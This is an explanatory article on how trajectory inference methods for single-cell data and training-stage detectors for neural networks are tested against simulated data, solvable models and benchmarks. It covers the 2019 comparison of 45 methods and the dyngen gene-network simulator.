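# Testing trajectory inference and training-stage detection against simulated data and solvable models

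## What is being tested, and what counts as a known answer

Trajectory inference methods in single-cell biology use measurements of many individual cells to estimate the order in which cells pass through a process such as development, and any points where the path branches. Stage detection is a similar problem in the study of neural networks, which learn by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. The task is to divide a network's training into periods separated by real changes in what the network has learned.

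Both kinds of method return an answer on almost any data, and the answer usually looks plausible. In *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, Fang, Gorin and Pachter (2025) simulated cells from four clusters and ran a standard trajectory analysis on them. The analysis produced a believable trajectory and a set of genes that seemed to change along it. The researchers knew this result was false because they had simulated the data themselves. To judge how far to trust these methods, researchers need more cases like this one, where they know the right answer before the method runs.

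### Putting cells in order

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules in individual cells, which indicates how active each gene is. The procedure destroys the cell, so a biologist studying how a stem cell turns into a blood cell cannot measure the same cell at two different times. *Regulatory Dynamics of Cell Differentiation Revealed by True Time Series* reports repeated measurements of single cells that have many nuclei, but researchers normally get only one measurement per mammalian cell.

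Trajectory inference is possible because cells do not all develop at the same pace. In *Pseudo-temporal ordering of individual cells reveals dynamics and regulators of cell fate*, Trapnell, Cacchiarelli and colleagues (2014) grew human myoblasts (the precursors of muscle cells), switched them to a medium that makes them mature, and captured 50 to 100 cells at each of four time points. Some cells already carried markers of mature muscle at the earliest time point after the switch, so collection time was a poor guide to how far a cell had developed.

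Their program, Monocle, ordered the cells by similarity instead. It treats each cell as a point in a space with one dimension per gene, reduces that space to a few dimensions, and joins the points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. The longest path through the tree becomes the main trajectory, and cells off that path form side branches. A cell's position along the path is its pseudotime. A trajectory's shape is called its topology, and it may be a line, a cycle, a bifurcation, a tree or a more general graph.

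Pseudotime has arbitrary units, so two cells one unit apart could be an hour or a day apart in development. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* relates pseudotime to the distance in gene expression from a chosen starting cell and notes that people often treat it as a proxy for developmental time. Fang and colleagues object that the field has not agreed on what pseudotime means.

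Trapnell and colleagues checked their ordering in two ways. Their method put subsets of as few as 50 cells in nearly the same order as in the full dataset, with a rank correlation of at least 0.8, and genes known to act early or late in muscle development appeared early or late in pseudotime. The subset check measures only consistency, and a method could produce the same wrong order each time. The gene check is better evidence, but it is possible only in tissues that biologists already understand well.

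More data would not settle the matter either. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, start from a bookkeeping equation for cells:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(cv) + Rc$$

Here *c* is the density of cells at each point in gene-expression space, *v* is their average velocity through that space, and *R* is the rate at which cells appear or vanish at each point through division, death or migration. The researcher can estimate *c* from a snapshot and wants to find *v*, but usually does not know *R*.

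Weinreb and colleagues give four reasons why *c* does not determine how cells move:

- The direction of flow depends on where cells enter and leave. If the data show a continuous row of states from A to B, new cells entering at A imply movement towards B, and new cells entering at B imply the reverse.
- *v* is an average. A slow net drift could come from every cell moving slowly one way, or from cells moving quickly both ways with a small imbalance.
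- Rotation leaves no trace in the density. A photograph of runners spread evenly around a circular track looks the same whichever way they are running.
- RNA counts miss some lasting properties of a cell, such as how its DNA is packed, and these can send two identical-looking cells to different fates.

Every trajectory method fills these gaps with assumptions, whether or not its documentation lists them. The user may have to name a starting cell, for example. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, a recent review, says that the inferred path depends on the choice of starting point, the density of sampling and the modelling assumptions, among other things. It adds that trajectories from snapshots do not establish which cells descend from which. Different assumptions can give different answers. *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods* describes a comparison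 of 45 methods and reports that the methods often contradicted one another on the same data.

### Dividing a training run

A neural network is much easier to observe than a cell. Training proceeds in numbered steps, and researchers can save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, at any step without disturbing the run. All the checkpoints of a run come from the same network and have step numbers, so researchers don't have to infer their order.

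A stage is a period of training in which one kind of change dominates. The unknown is the stage boundary, the step at which one stage ends and the next begins. A stage detector is any procedure that takes a series of checkpoints and returns stage boundaries.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the detectors in current use. The crudest looks for a bump in the loss curve, which tracks the network's error during training. Most transitions are too small to show up there. A network may learn many abilities, each quite suddenly, while the total loss falls smoothly because the drops happen at different times. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a flat derivative of the loss is not evidence that nothing happened.

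Other detectors track a single ability. One score for language models subtracts the loss at the 50th token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word) from the loss at the 500th, which isolates how much the model gains from extra context. Still others fit a hidden Markov model to several training metrics at once. This represents the training run as movement between a small number of unobserved states, and each switch of state is a candidate boundary. A hidden Markov model assigns every checkpoint to a state even if the run had no distinct phases.

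Two people with access to every checkpoint can still place a boundary at different steps because they use different rules, a further difficulty that has no exact counterpart in the ordering of cells. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) gives a clear example from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and only much later starts to handle new ones. The paper counts a run as past the transition from the first time its score crosses 0.95. Another reasonable rule would classify each checkpoint by its own score. Some runs dropped back below 0.95 long after grokking, so the choice of rule changed the label of 47 recorded points.

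The reference boundaries and the detector's boundaries can mark different events. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the local learning coefficient, a measure of how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance falls, and places boundaries at the plateaus before and after a change in its curve. An algorithm that looks for the steepest point of the same curve would put its boundary in the middle of one of the paper's stages. Scoring one against the other would produce large errors even if both methods worked correctly, so a fair test has to define a boundary before anyone runs a detector.

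The choice of metric also affects whether a change looks abrupt. Barez and colleagues note that exact-match accuracy, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, can jump while the probability that the model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly. They also cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, so the choice of metric does not explain every jump. But they regard it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the network. An ordinary training run therefore has no agreed list of stage boundaries to check a detector against.

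### Where a known answer comes from

Ground truth is the order, path, transition time or other quantity that the tester knows independently of the method being tested. It can come from four sources, which differ in how much the tester controls.

Labels from outside the data give the tester the least control. A biologist can sort cells by a marker before sequencing them, or mix cells in known proportions, and then check whether the inferred trajectory agrees. Benchmark builders call a real dataset a gold standard if its reference path comes from such a source, and a silver standard if it does not. The nearest equivalent for a network is separate evidence that a particular internal mechanism formed during a particular window of training. Labels usually put cells or checkpoints into a few coarse groups and leave the order within each group unknown.

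The distinction between gold and silver matters because a reference drawn from the same data can share the method's mistakes. Change-point detection, which looks for abrupt changes in a series, has a similar problem. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) scores algorithms against change points that human annotators marked in each series, so a high score means agreement with the annotators. Because the annotators may disagree with one another, the benchmark averages recall over them.

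A simulator gives more control. The programmer writes rules for how genes switch one another on and off, generates cells from those rules, and records each cell's true position. The simulated cells are less realistic, because they follow only the rules the programmer thought to include.

Some systems are simple enough for an exact formula. In deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, theory gives the time at which the network learns each part of its task. For certain other models, mathematicians can work out the true local learning coefficient or the best possible predictor. The drawback is that these systems are so simple. A deep linear network, for example, can only compute a linear function of its input, however many layers it has.

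In a null case, the tester knows there is nothing to find. The data might be a random walk with no stages, or unrelated cells with no path between them, as in the simulation by Fang and colleagues. A null case cannot measure sensitivity, because a method that never finds anything would pass.

### Three separate questions

When people say that a method "works" on test data, they can mean that it recovers true structure, that it doesn't report structure that is absent, or that its success on the test case carries over to real data.

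Simulators and exact formulas mainly test whether a method recovers known structure, and null cases test whether it finds structure that isn't there. Good performance on one of these tests implies little about the others. A detector that marks a boundary at every checkpoint will catch every true boundary, but it will also find false stages in a random walk. A detector that finds no stages in a random walk may find none in any data.

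Whether success carries over to real data is the hardest of the three to settle, because no score on a test case can answer it alone. A simulator may share the assumptions of the method it tests. For example, Weinreb and colleagues built a method that assumes cells do not oscillate. A high score on simulated cells without oscillation would show that the algorithm solves its equations, but not that real cells meet the assumption. They therefore also simulated cells that do oscillate, and found circumstances in which ignoring the oscillation seriously harmed the results. For someone with real data, evidence of how a method fails when its assumptions are wrong is more useful than another high score under ideal conditions.

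### Scoring a list of boundaries

An inferred trajectory needs at least two scores, one for the order of the cells and one for the topology, since a method can order cells well along a line and miss a branch. Boundaries are simpler to score, and change-point detection has standard measures for them. Precision is the share of reported boundaries that are correct, and recall is the share of true boundaries that the detector found. Detectors rarely find the exact step, so the tester also sets a tolerance, which is how far a reported boundary can be from the true one and still count as correct.

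In an invented example, a run has true boundaries at steps 100, 400 and 900. A detector reports boundaries at 110, 390, 600 and 1,400, and the tolerance is 50 steps. The reports at 110 and 390 match the true boundaries at 100 and 400, and the other two match nothing. Precision is 0.5 because two of the four reports are right. Recall is 0.67 because two of the three true boundaries have a match. The table gives the scores at other tolerances, with each true boundary paired with at most one report and vice versa.

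| Tolerance (steps) | Correct matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The detector's output is the same in every row. At a tolerance of 5 it looks useless, and at 300 it has perfect recall, because the boundary it reports at 600 counts as a match for the true boundary at 900. Few people would accept that match. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) excludes it by requiring the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest gap between true boundaries, which is 300 steps in this example.

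Scores can also depend on how a method treats an error exactly equal to the tolerance. That review doesn't count such a report as a match, while *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) does. Both correct reports in the example are off by exactly 10 steps, so with a tolerance of 10, the detector scores zero under the review's rule and still scores 0.5 and 0.67 under the 2026 paper's rule.

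A sensible tolerance depends on how the detector works and how often the researchers saved checkpoints. Some detectors compare a window of recent data with an earlier one. *Change Point Detection with Generative Models* (2026) points out that their signal peaks only after the recent window has filled with data from after the change, so they tend to detect changes late. If checkpoints are 100 steps apart, a tolerance of 50 steps may be too strict for the data. Researchers also often plot training on a logarithmic scale, and a fixed number of steps is a poor measure of error there, because 50 steps is half of the training done by step 100 but under 6% of that done by step 900.

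Neither score is enough on its own. If the detector in the example had reported a boundary every 50 steps from 50 to 1,500, it would have made 30 reports and found all three true boundaries, for a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1. Many detectors have an adjustable threshold that trades one score against the other. *Change Point Detection with Generative Models* computes both scores at every threshold and reports the area under the resulting curve. This keeps a lucky choice of threshold from deciding the result, but a researcher with a single real run still has to choose a threshold.

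Null cases, which are runs with no stages, need different treatment. They have no true boundaries, so recall is zero divided by zero, and so is precision if the detector reports no boundaries. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* avoids this by adding a trivial boundary at the first time point to both the true and the reported boundaries. Recall on a null case is then always 1, and a detector that reports three false boundaries gets a precision of 0.25. The number of false boundaries is easier to interpret than these scores.

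## The comparison of 45 trajectory-inference methods

Wouter Saelens, Robrecht Cannoodt, Helena Todorov and Yvan Saeys published the standard comparison of trajectory inference methods in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2019. They ran 45 methods on 110 real and 229 synthetic datasets, each with a reference trajectory, and scored how closely each method's output matched the reference. They also measured each method's speed and how much its output changes when the data change slightly. Developers of newer methods still use the same datasets and scoring code, so the comparison's strengths and flaws affect much of what the field knows about its tools.

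### A common format for trajectories

Some methods return a single number for each cell, while others return linked clusters or a graph that joins individual cells. Saelens and colleagues converted all these outputs to one format, in which a trajectory is a network of milestones (landmark states of the process) joined by edges of known length. Each cell has percentages that add up to 100 and give its position between milestones. A cell with 30% at milestone A and 70% at milestone B is 70% of the way from A to B. Near a branching point, a cell that is not yet committed to a fate can have percentages at three or more milestones.

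Converting a method's output to the common format can affect its score. If a method only sorts cells into clusters, the conversion places every cell exactly on a milestone, so the method can't score well on fine ordering. The team asked the developers of every method to comment on the code that ran it and converted its output. About a third replied, and the team improved the code in response. The conversion still loses some information. For example, the method Ouija estimates how uncertain each cell's position is, but the format has no place for that.

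The team sorted trajectories into seven types:

| Type | Shape |
|---|---|
| Cycle | A closed loop without branches |
| Linear | One path with two ends |
| Bifurcation | One point where a path splits in two, or where two paths merge |
| Multifurcation | One point where a path splits into three or more |
| Tree | Several branching points, with branches that never rejoin |
| Connected graph | Branches may rejoin or form loops |
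| Disconnected graph | Two or more separate trajectories |

Some methods can return only one of these shapes. A linear method draws a line through the cells even if they lie on a tree. Other methods choose the shape from the data, which is harder. Most of the 45 methods can return only lines or, at most, trees, and only a few can return cycles or disconnected graphs.

### Where the reference trajectories came from

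For real data, the team searched a public archive for single-cell datasets that sample different stages of a process. Each dataset's reference consists of a grouping of the cells, taken from the original study, and the links between the groups. For gold-standard datasets, the grouping came from a source such as cell sorting, the origin of the sample or the time of collection. For silver-standard datasets, it usually came from the original researchers' clustering of the expression values.

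The gold standard is not fully independent, because only the grouping of cells has to come from an outside source. The team took the links between groups from the network that the original researchers had validated or considered most likely. Collection time is also an imperfect label, because it would put the cells that matured early in Trapnell and colleagues' experiment at the start of the path.

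Real references are also coarse because they place every cell in a group exactly on that group's milestone. They contain no order within a group, so no score can show whether a method ordered those cells correctly.

Later users of the silver datasets describe a further problem, which is that methods resembling the one used in the original study have an advantage. Smolander, Junttila and colleagues (2021) say in *scShaper* that these datasets have continuous pseudotimes, which the original researchers produced with trajectory inference methods. *Cell-connectivity-guided trajectory inference from single-cell data* (2023) describes some of the silver references as continuous and others as discrete. The advantage exists with either kind of reference.

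Gold-standard data with branches are scarce. *A robust and accurate single-cell data trajectory inference method using ensemble pseudotime* (2023), which presents the scTEP method, used the human and mouse gold-standard datasets, of which 17 were linear and 9 had other shapes. *PHLOWER leverages single-cell multimodal data to infer complex, multi-branching cell differentiation trajectories* (2025) required real datasets with a single root and at least three branches. Only 4 of the 33 it used from the collection were gold standard.

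Synthetic data fill much of this gap. Saelens and colleagues used four simulators:

- dyngen simulates cells from a gene regulatory network.
- dyntoy gives each gene a random gradient of expression over the trajectory.
- PROSSTT mixes expression programs that change by a random walk along the path.
- Splatter draws curved paths between states with different expression profiles.

Each simulation was modelled on one of ten varied real datasets, matching it in properties such as the number of cells. The simulator PROSSTT crashed so often that it produced output for only 19 of its 50 planned datasets.

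The share of real data differs between trajectory shapes. *Cell-connectivity-guided trajectory inference from single-cell data* counts 69 linear datasets, 44 bifurcations, 16 multifurcations and 87 trees, and 80 of these 216 are real. Smolander and colleagues report that 39 of the linear datasets are real. That leaves 41 real datasets among the 147 with branches, so nearly three quarters of the branching datasets are simulated.

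### Prior information

Some methods can't run without extra information, such as a starting cell, the end cells, the number of branches, a grouping of the cells or the time each cell was collected. The team supplied this information only to methods that required it, and took it from the reference trajectory.

The prior information was therefore always consistent with the reference trajectory. On real data, a method that needed a grouping received the reference groups and had to infer only the links between them and the order of the cells. On synthetic data, a method that needed continuous time received the simulator's internal clock. Saelens and colleagues warn that such strong information can introduce a large bias. But the information may not have changed the ranking much. In an earlier version of the comparison, which covered 29 methods, those that received prior information ranked in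 the middle on average.

Someone with new data may have to guess the starting cell. The comparison covers only correct guesses, so it doesn't show how badly methods fail when the guess is wrong.

### Four measures of accuracy

Four metrics compare an inferred trajectory with its reference.

**Topology.** The Hamming-Ipsen-Mikhailov (HIM) score compares the two milestone networks without using the cells. It combines two measures, the difference in edge lengths and the difference in the number of edges at each milestone. Identical networks score 1.

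**Branches.** The F1 score measures whether the same cells share a branch in the reference and predicted trajectories. The overlap between a reference branch and a predicted branch is the number of cells in both divided by the number in either. Recovery is the average of each reference branch's best overlap, relevance is the same average for the predicted branches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference has a stem and two branches with 30 cells each, and a method puts all 90 cells on one line. Every overlap is 30/90, so recovery, relevance and F1 are all 0.33. The opposite mistake, splitting a true line of 90 cells into three equal branches, also scores 0.33.

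Researchers often infer trajectories to find the genes that change along them. The important-genes metric uses a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to relate gene expression to the cells' distances from the milestones. The model gives each gene an importance value, and the score is the correlation between the values from the reference trajectory and those from the predicted one, with more weight on genes that are important in the reference.

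**Cell positions.** The last metric compares distances between cells, measured along the trajectory. If two cells are on different branches, the distance runs through the branching point, so they can be far apart even if they have the same pseudotime. To save time, the team measured distances from a sample of 100 cells in each trajectory to all the others. The score is the correlation between the reference and predicted distances.

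In a small example of this metric, four cells A, B, C and D have true positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and a method swaps the last two, placing C at 3 and D at 2.

| Pair | True distance | Distance after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 3 |
| A and D | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and D | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 10, and the squares in each add up to 20. The products of the two columns add up to 18. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is therefore

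$$r = \frac{18 - 10^2/6}{20 - 10^2/6} = \frac{1.33}{3.33} = 0.40$$

Saelens and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank before doing the same calculation. That gives 6.5/15, or 0.43.

The metric is stricter than the more familiar rank correlation between true and inferred positions, which is 0.8 here. Similar mistakes can also get different scores. If the method had swapped B and C instead, the rank correlation would still be 0.8, but the distance score would fall to 0.17. One swap changes most of the distances when there are only four cells, but it would have a tiny effect among hundreds.

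Now suppose the method reverses the whole order and puts the cells at 3, 2, 1 and 0. For a line of length *L*, reversal moves a cell from *x* to *L − x*, and

$$|(L - x_i) - (L - x_j)| = |x_i - x_j|$$

On a line, a method that puts the mature cells first and the stem cells last would get a perfect score. Reversing the order leaves every distance between cells the same, so the score based on those distances is exactly 1. The other three metrics can't detect the error either, because the network has the same shape, its one branch holds the same cells, and each cell's distances to the two ends are only swapped.

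Some methods, such as StemID, try to infer direction, but on a linear trajectory these metrics give them the same score whether they get it right or wrong. There is a case for ignoring direction, since Weinreb and colleagues showed that a snapshot does not determine which way cells are moving, and many users name a starting cell anyway.

### One overall score

To rank the methods, the team combined four metrics over 339 datasets. They rescaled the scores on each dataset to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then mapped the results back to a range from 0 to 1. This gives easy and hard datasets equal influence. It also makes the scores relative, so a method can score high on a dataset where every method did badly, as long as the others did worse.

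Next they averaged the scores within each combination of data source and topology, then across sources, and then across topologies. The last step stops the many linear datasets from dominating the result. When averaging across sources, they gave more weight to sources whose scores agreed better with the scores on gold-standard data, which limits the influence of doubtful silver labels.

Finally, they combined the four metrics by taking their geometric mean, which penalises a method that fails on one of them. A method with three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52.

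A method also scored zero on any dataset where it crashed, ran for more than an hour or needed more than 16 GB of memory. This rule makes sense for someone choosing software, but a low accuracy score can then come from a slow program as well as from a wrong trajectory.

### What the comparison found

No method was best on every kind of data. PAGA, Slingshot and SCORPIUS were among the few that did well on all four of accuracy, speed, stability and ease of use. Slingshot tended to do better on simple topologies, while PAGA, pCreode and RaceID/StemID scored higher on trees and more complex topologies.

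Methods often ranked differently on different metrics. Monocle and PAGA Tree (a version of PAGA) did better on topology, while Slingshot was better at ordering cells and assigning them to branches. In the 29-method version, methods that can return only a line ordered cells best, even on data with branches. The team suggested that the more flexible methods might have weaker ordering algorithms. So a high position score is poor evidence that a method found the right shape.

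Most methods were biased towards one level of complexity. Slingshot's trajectories tended to have too few branches, while PAGA, pCreode and Monocle DDRTree tended to return complex shapes. A method that usually returns a tree will do well on trees whether or not it can tell them from lines, so some of the results by topology are less impressive than they look. In the 29-method version, methods rarely found the exact shape. Monocle DDRTree was by far the best at recovering trees, and it found the correct one in 12% of cases. Slingshot found the correct shape for about half of the bifurcating datasets. In the published version, methods still misjudged the complexity of some synthetic trajectories that a person could easily see in a plot.

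A simple baseline did surprisingly well on linear trajectories. The method, called Component 1, uses the first principal component of the data (the direction of greatest variation) as pseudotime. According to Smolander and colleagues, it ranked among the top three of the 12 linear methods. Either the more elaborate linear methods add little, or many of the linear datasets are easy.

Saelens and colleagues also asked how many methods a user would need to try, leaving out methods that need strong prior information. They counted a result as near-best if its overall score was at least 95% of the highest score on that dataset. The best single method gave a near-best result on about 27% of datasets, and at least one method in a set of seven did so on up to 74%. They concluded that users should try several methods, especially when they don't know the topology in advance.

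The 74% is an upper limit on what a user could gain from those seven methods, because it assumes that the user can pick out the best of the seven trajectories. The team could do that because they had the reference, which a biologist with new data doesn't have. Even the best of the seven trajectories may be wrong.

Scores on silver-standard and synthetic data had correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 with scores on gold-standard data. The team takes this as confirmation that the gold references are accurate and the synthetic data are relevant. The correlation is good evidence that a method that does well on one source will tend to do well on another, but some of the agreement may come from methods that crash or time out on every source. It also provides little evidence about shapes that are rare in the gold-standard data, which are the shapes researchers most need simulators for.

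### Speed and stability

To measure speed, the team scaled five real datasets up and down and ran each method on them for up to an hour. They then fitted a model to predict running time from the number of cells and genes. The model predicts that most of the tree and graph methods would need more than an hour on a dataset with 10,000 cells and 10,000 genes, roughly the size of a typical experiment at the time. For more than half of all the methods, running time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of cells. Only a handful of the tree and graph methods, including PAGA, would process a million cells within a day.

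These figures are extrapolations, because the largest dataset in the speed test had a million values (cells multiplied by genes), while a dataset of 10,000 cells and 10,000 genes has a hundred million. However, the predicted running times correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual times on the main benchmark.

To test stability, the team took ten random subsamples of each selected dataset, keeping 95% of the cells and 95% of the genes, and measured how similar a method's trajectories were across the subsamples. The team varied the data because quite a few programs reset their random number generator to the same state at every run, according to *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*, the team's blog post of the same title as the paper. Such a program gives identical output when run twice on the same data, even if a tiny change in the data would produce a very different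 trajectory.

Methods with a fixed topology were stable, as the team expected, since they have less freedom to vary. Even a method that always returned the same line would pass the stability test. Among the methods that choose a topology, Slingshot was more stable than PAGA, which was more stable than pCreode and Monocle DDRTree.

### Objections to the comparison

The team ran each method as its tutorial or example script did, without tuning it to each dataset. An expert user might get better results, especially from a method whose default settings favour one topology. The team acknowledged this in the 29-method version and planned to add a tuning procedure later. In the published paper, they advise users to confirm any trajectory with several methods, partly to guard against a bad choice of settings. This helps less if the methods work in similar ways. Almost half of the methods in the 29-method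 version used a minimum spanning tree, as Monocle did in 2014, so they may well make the same mistake.

Another concern is that the team replaced three of the four metrics between the preprint and the final version, according to the blog post. Changing metrics after the first results can bias a ranking, even unintentionally. The team's defence is that they chose the final four using written rules. They altered datasets in known ways, such as by moving cells or adding branches, and checked whether each metric responded as the rules required.

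Two members of the team, Cannoodt and Saelens, are also among the developers of SCORPIUS, one of the few methods that did well on all four criteria. The team published its code and data, so anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the comparison.

The lack of null cases is a bigger gap for anyone who wants to know when to believe a trajectory. All 339 datasets contain at least one trajectory, so the scores measure how well methods recover a path that exists, but not how often they invent one. Datasets with disconnected graphs come closest to a null case, because a method loses points for topology if it joins two separate processes, but each piece still contains a real path. The 29-method version listed data with no clear trajectory as a future test, but the published paper does not include such a test.

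### Later uses of the benchmark

The team released its datasets, metrics and converters as a set of software packages called dynverse, and developers soon began using them to test new methods. The same four researchers did so in *TinGa* (Todorov, Cannoodt and colleagues, 2020), which compared a new method with five existing ones on 250 real and synthetic datasets.

Smolander and colleagues used the 69 linear datasets to test scShaper, which combines many rough orderings of the cells into one smooth pseudotime. They found that it ordered cells more accurately than SCORPIUS, Slingshot, TinGa and three other methods, and that it did particularly well on important genes. They had set its parameters on simulated spirals and sine waves to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. This precaution matters more as the benchmark gets older, because every developer can look up the answers.

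Their test also shows that the choice of datasets changes what the overall score measures. On linear data, a method that can return only a line always scores 1 for topology and for branches, so only the other two metrics can distinguish between such methods. Slingshot and TinGa must infer that the data form a line, whereas scShaper assumes it. The result is useful to a researcher who already knows that the process is linear, but it doesn't show that scShaper is the better choice when the shape is unknown.

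Other developers have made different selections. *One Cell At a Time (OCAT)* (2022) used 28 gold-standard datasets and condensed 16 dynverse metrics into five scores, while *scCRT* (2024) used 54 real and 81 synthetic datasets. The PHLOWER paper left the method Slicer out of its final results because Slicer had performed poorly. Readers can't combine these results into one ranking of old and new methods because the datasets, metrics and competitors differ from paper to paper.

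Some researchers use the collection to test other steps of the analysis. *scBFA* (2019) kept Slingshot fixed, varied the method for reducing the data to a few dimensions, and compared the resulting trajectories on 20 gold-standard datasets. *Compositional data modeling of high-dimensional single cell RNA-seq (CoDA-hd)* (2025) did something similar for normalisation, the step that makes counts from different cells comparable, using 22 datasets that included 15 of the gold-standard ones. Both papers judge methods by the resulting trajectories, so any weakness in Slingshot or in the reference labels carries over to their conclusions.

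*scTimeBench* (Osakwe, Huang and Li, 2026), a more recent comparison by another group, tested ten methods of a related kind, which use cells from several known collection times, on eight datasets from four species. Several of the methods were good at predicting what cells would look like at time points missing from their training data, but often failed to preserve biological signals. This resembles the disagreement between metrics in the 2019 comparison, in that a method can do well on one reasonable measure and poorly on another that matters to biologists.

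Other comparisons evaluate RNA velocity methods, which estimate the direction of change from the proportions of newly made and processed RNA in each cell. These comparisons include *Benchmarking RNA velocity methods across 17 independent studies* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) and *Comprehensive benchmarking of RNA velocity methods across single-cell datasets* (2026). RNA velocity methods use information that the 45 methods did not have, so these results can't update the 2019 ranking. For ordinary trajectory inference, *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* (2026) still refers readers to dynverse for how to evaluate a method.

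## dyngen: simulating cells from a gene regulatory network

Some of the synthetic data in the 2019 comparison came from dyngen, a simulator built by members of the same team. The user specifies which genes switch others on or off, and these interactions determine the path the simulated cells follow. *Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells* (Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program turns a small diagram of gene interactions into a table of RNA counts.

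### From modules to a gene network

The user begins with a module network. A module is a group of genes whose expression rises and falls together, and each link between modules activates or represses with a given strength. The pattern of links largely determines the trajectory's topology. A chain in which each module activates the next gives a linear trajectory, which becomes a cycle if the last module represses the first. Two modules that repress each other give a bifurcation. To simulate paths that merge, dyngen lets the cells split during an unsampled warm-up period, then removes the difference between them.

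The package manual, *dyngen* (Cannoodt and Saelens, 2026), lists 14 ready-made module networks, including trees and disconnected graphs. Users can also assemble their own from standard pieces.

dyngen then fills the network with three kinds of gene. Transcription factors regulate other genes, and each module gets at least one. Target genes respond to the transcription factors, either directly or through other targets. dyngen copies their links from published networks of real genes, with at most five regulators per gene by default. Housekeeping genes have a separate network and take no part in the process.

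Only transcription factors can regulate transcription factors, so the target genes reflect a simulated cell's path but don't influence it. By default there is one transcription factor per module, with 100 target genes and 50 housekeeping genes, so a few genes determine the path.

### Reactions and their rates

For each gene, dyngen tracks the numbers of unspliced RNA, mature RNA and protein molecules in the cell. Six reactions change these numbers. Transcription makes one unspliced RNA molecule, splicing turns it into a mature one, and translation makes a protein from a mature RNA without using it up. The other three reactions are degradation reactions, one for each kind of molecule, and each removes one molecule at a time.

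Every reaction has a propensity, which is its expected rate. Multiplying the propensity by a very short time interval gives the probability that the reaction happens in that interval. For every reaction except transcription, the propensity is a constant times the number of molecules available. If a gene has 40 mature RNA molecules and each decays at a rate of 0.2 per hour, the propensity of decay is 8 per hour.

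The propensity of transcription depends on the proteins that regulate the gene. With a single regulator, the gene's promoter (the stretch of DNA where transcription starts) is either free or occupied. The probability that it is occupied is

$$P(\text{occupied}) = \frac{\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \left(\frac{y}{k}\right)^n$$

where *y* is the amount of regulator protein, *k* is the amount at which the promoter is occupied half the time, and *n*, the Hill coefficient, sets how sharply occupancy rises with *y*. If the regulator is a repressor, the gene is active only while the promoter is free, and the propensity is the maximum rate *r* divided by 1 + ν.

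A promoter with *N* regulators has 2^*N* possible states, or 1,024 for ten regulators. To avoid adding up all the states, dyngen treats the promoter as silent whenever a repressor is bound. The propensity then has a compact form:

$$f = r\,\frac{b - s^{A} + \prod_{\text{activators}}(\nu_i + s)}{\prod_{\text{all regulators}}(\nu_i + 1)}$$

Here *b* is the gene's activity when nothing is bound, *A* is the number of activators, and *s* lies between 0 and 1. At *s* = 0, full activity requires every activator to be bound, and at *s* = 1, any one of them is enough.

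Cannoodt and colleagues based the rates on measurements of 5,000 mammalian genes, but multiplied the transcription rate by ten. This produces more molecules, which makes random fluctuations matter less, so the simulated cells are probably less noisy than they would be with the measured rates.

### Two genes that repress each other

A model with only two genes shows how repression produces a branch. In this simplified version, *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two proteins, and each gene makes its protein in one step instead of going through RNA:

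$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{1+(y/k)^n} - \delta x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{1+(x/k)^n} - \delta y$$

β is the maximum production rate, and δ is the rate at which each molecule disappears. Because the genes are identical, the system always has a balanced state in which both proteins have the same level *m* and production equals loss.

Now suppose that *x* is slightly above *m* and *y* slightly below. The extra *x* reduces the production of *y*, and the shortage of *y* increases the production of *x*, so repression widens the gap. Loss narrows it, because the more abundant protein loses more molecules. For a small gap *D* = *x* − *y*, the two effects combine to give

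$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \delta\,(G-1)\,D, \qquad G = \frac{n\,(m/k)^n}{1+(m/k)^n}$$

The gap closes and the cell returns to equal expression if *G* is below 1, but the gap grows exponentially if *G* is above 1. With *n* = 1, *G* is always below 1, so the genes cannot produce a branch however strongly they are expressed. With *n* = 2, *G* exceeds 1 when *m* is greater than *k*, which requires β to be greater than 2δ*k*.

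The table shows three cases with *n* = 2, *k* = 10 molecules and δ = 1 per hour.

| Maximum production β (per hour) | Equal level *m* | *G* | A small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.64 | closes |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 | is at the threshold |
| 100 | 20 | 1.6 | doubles about every 70 minutes |

The last case also has two stable states, one with about 99 molecules of *x* and 1 of *y*, and the other with the numbers reversed. These are the ends of the two branches.

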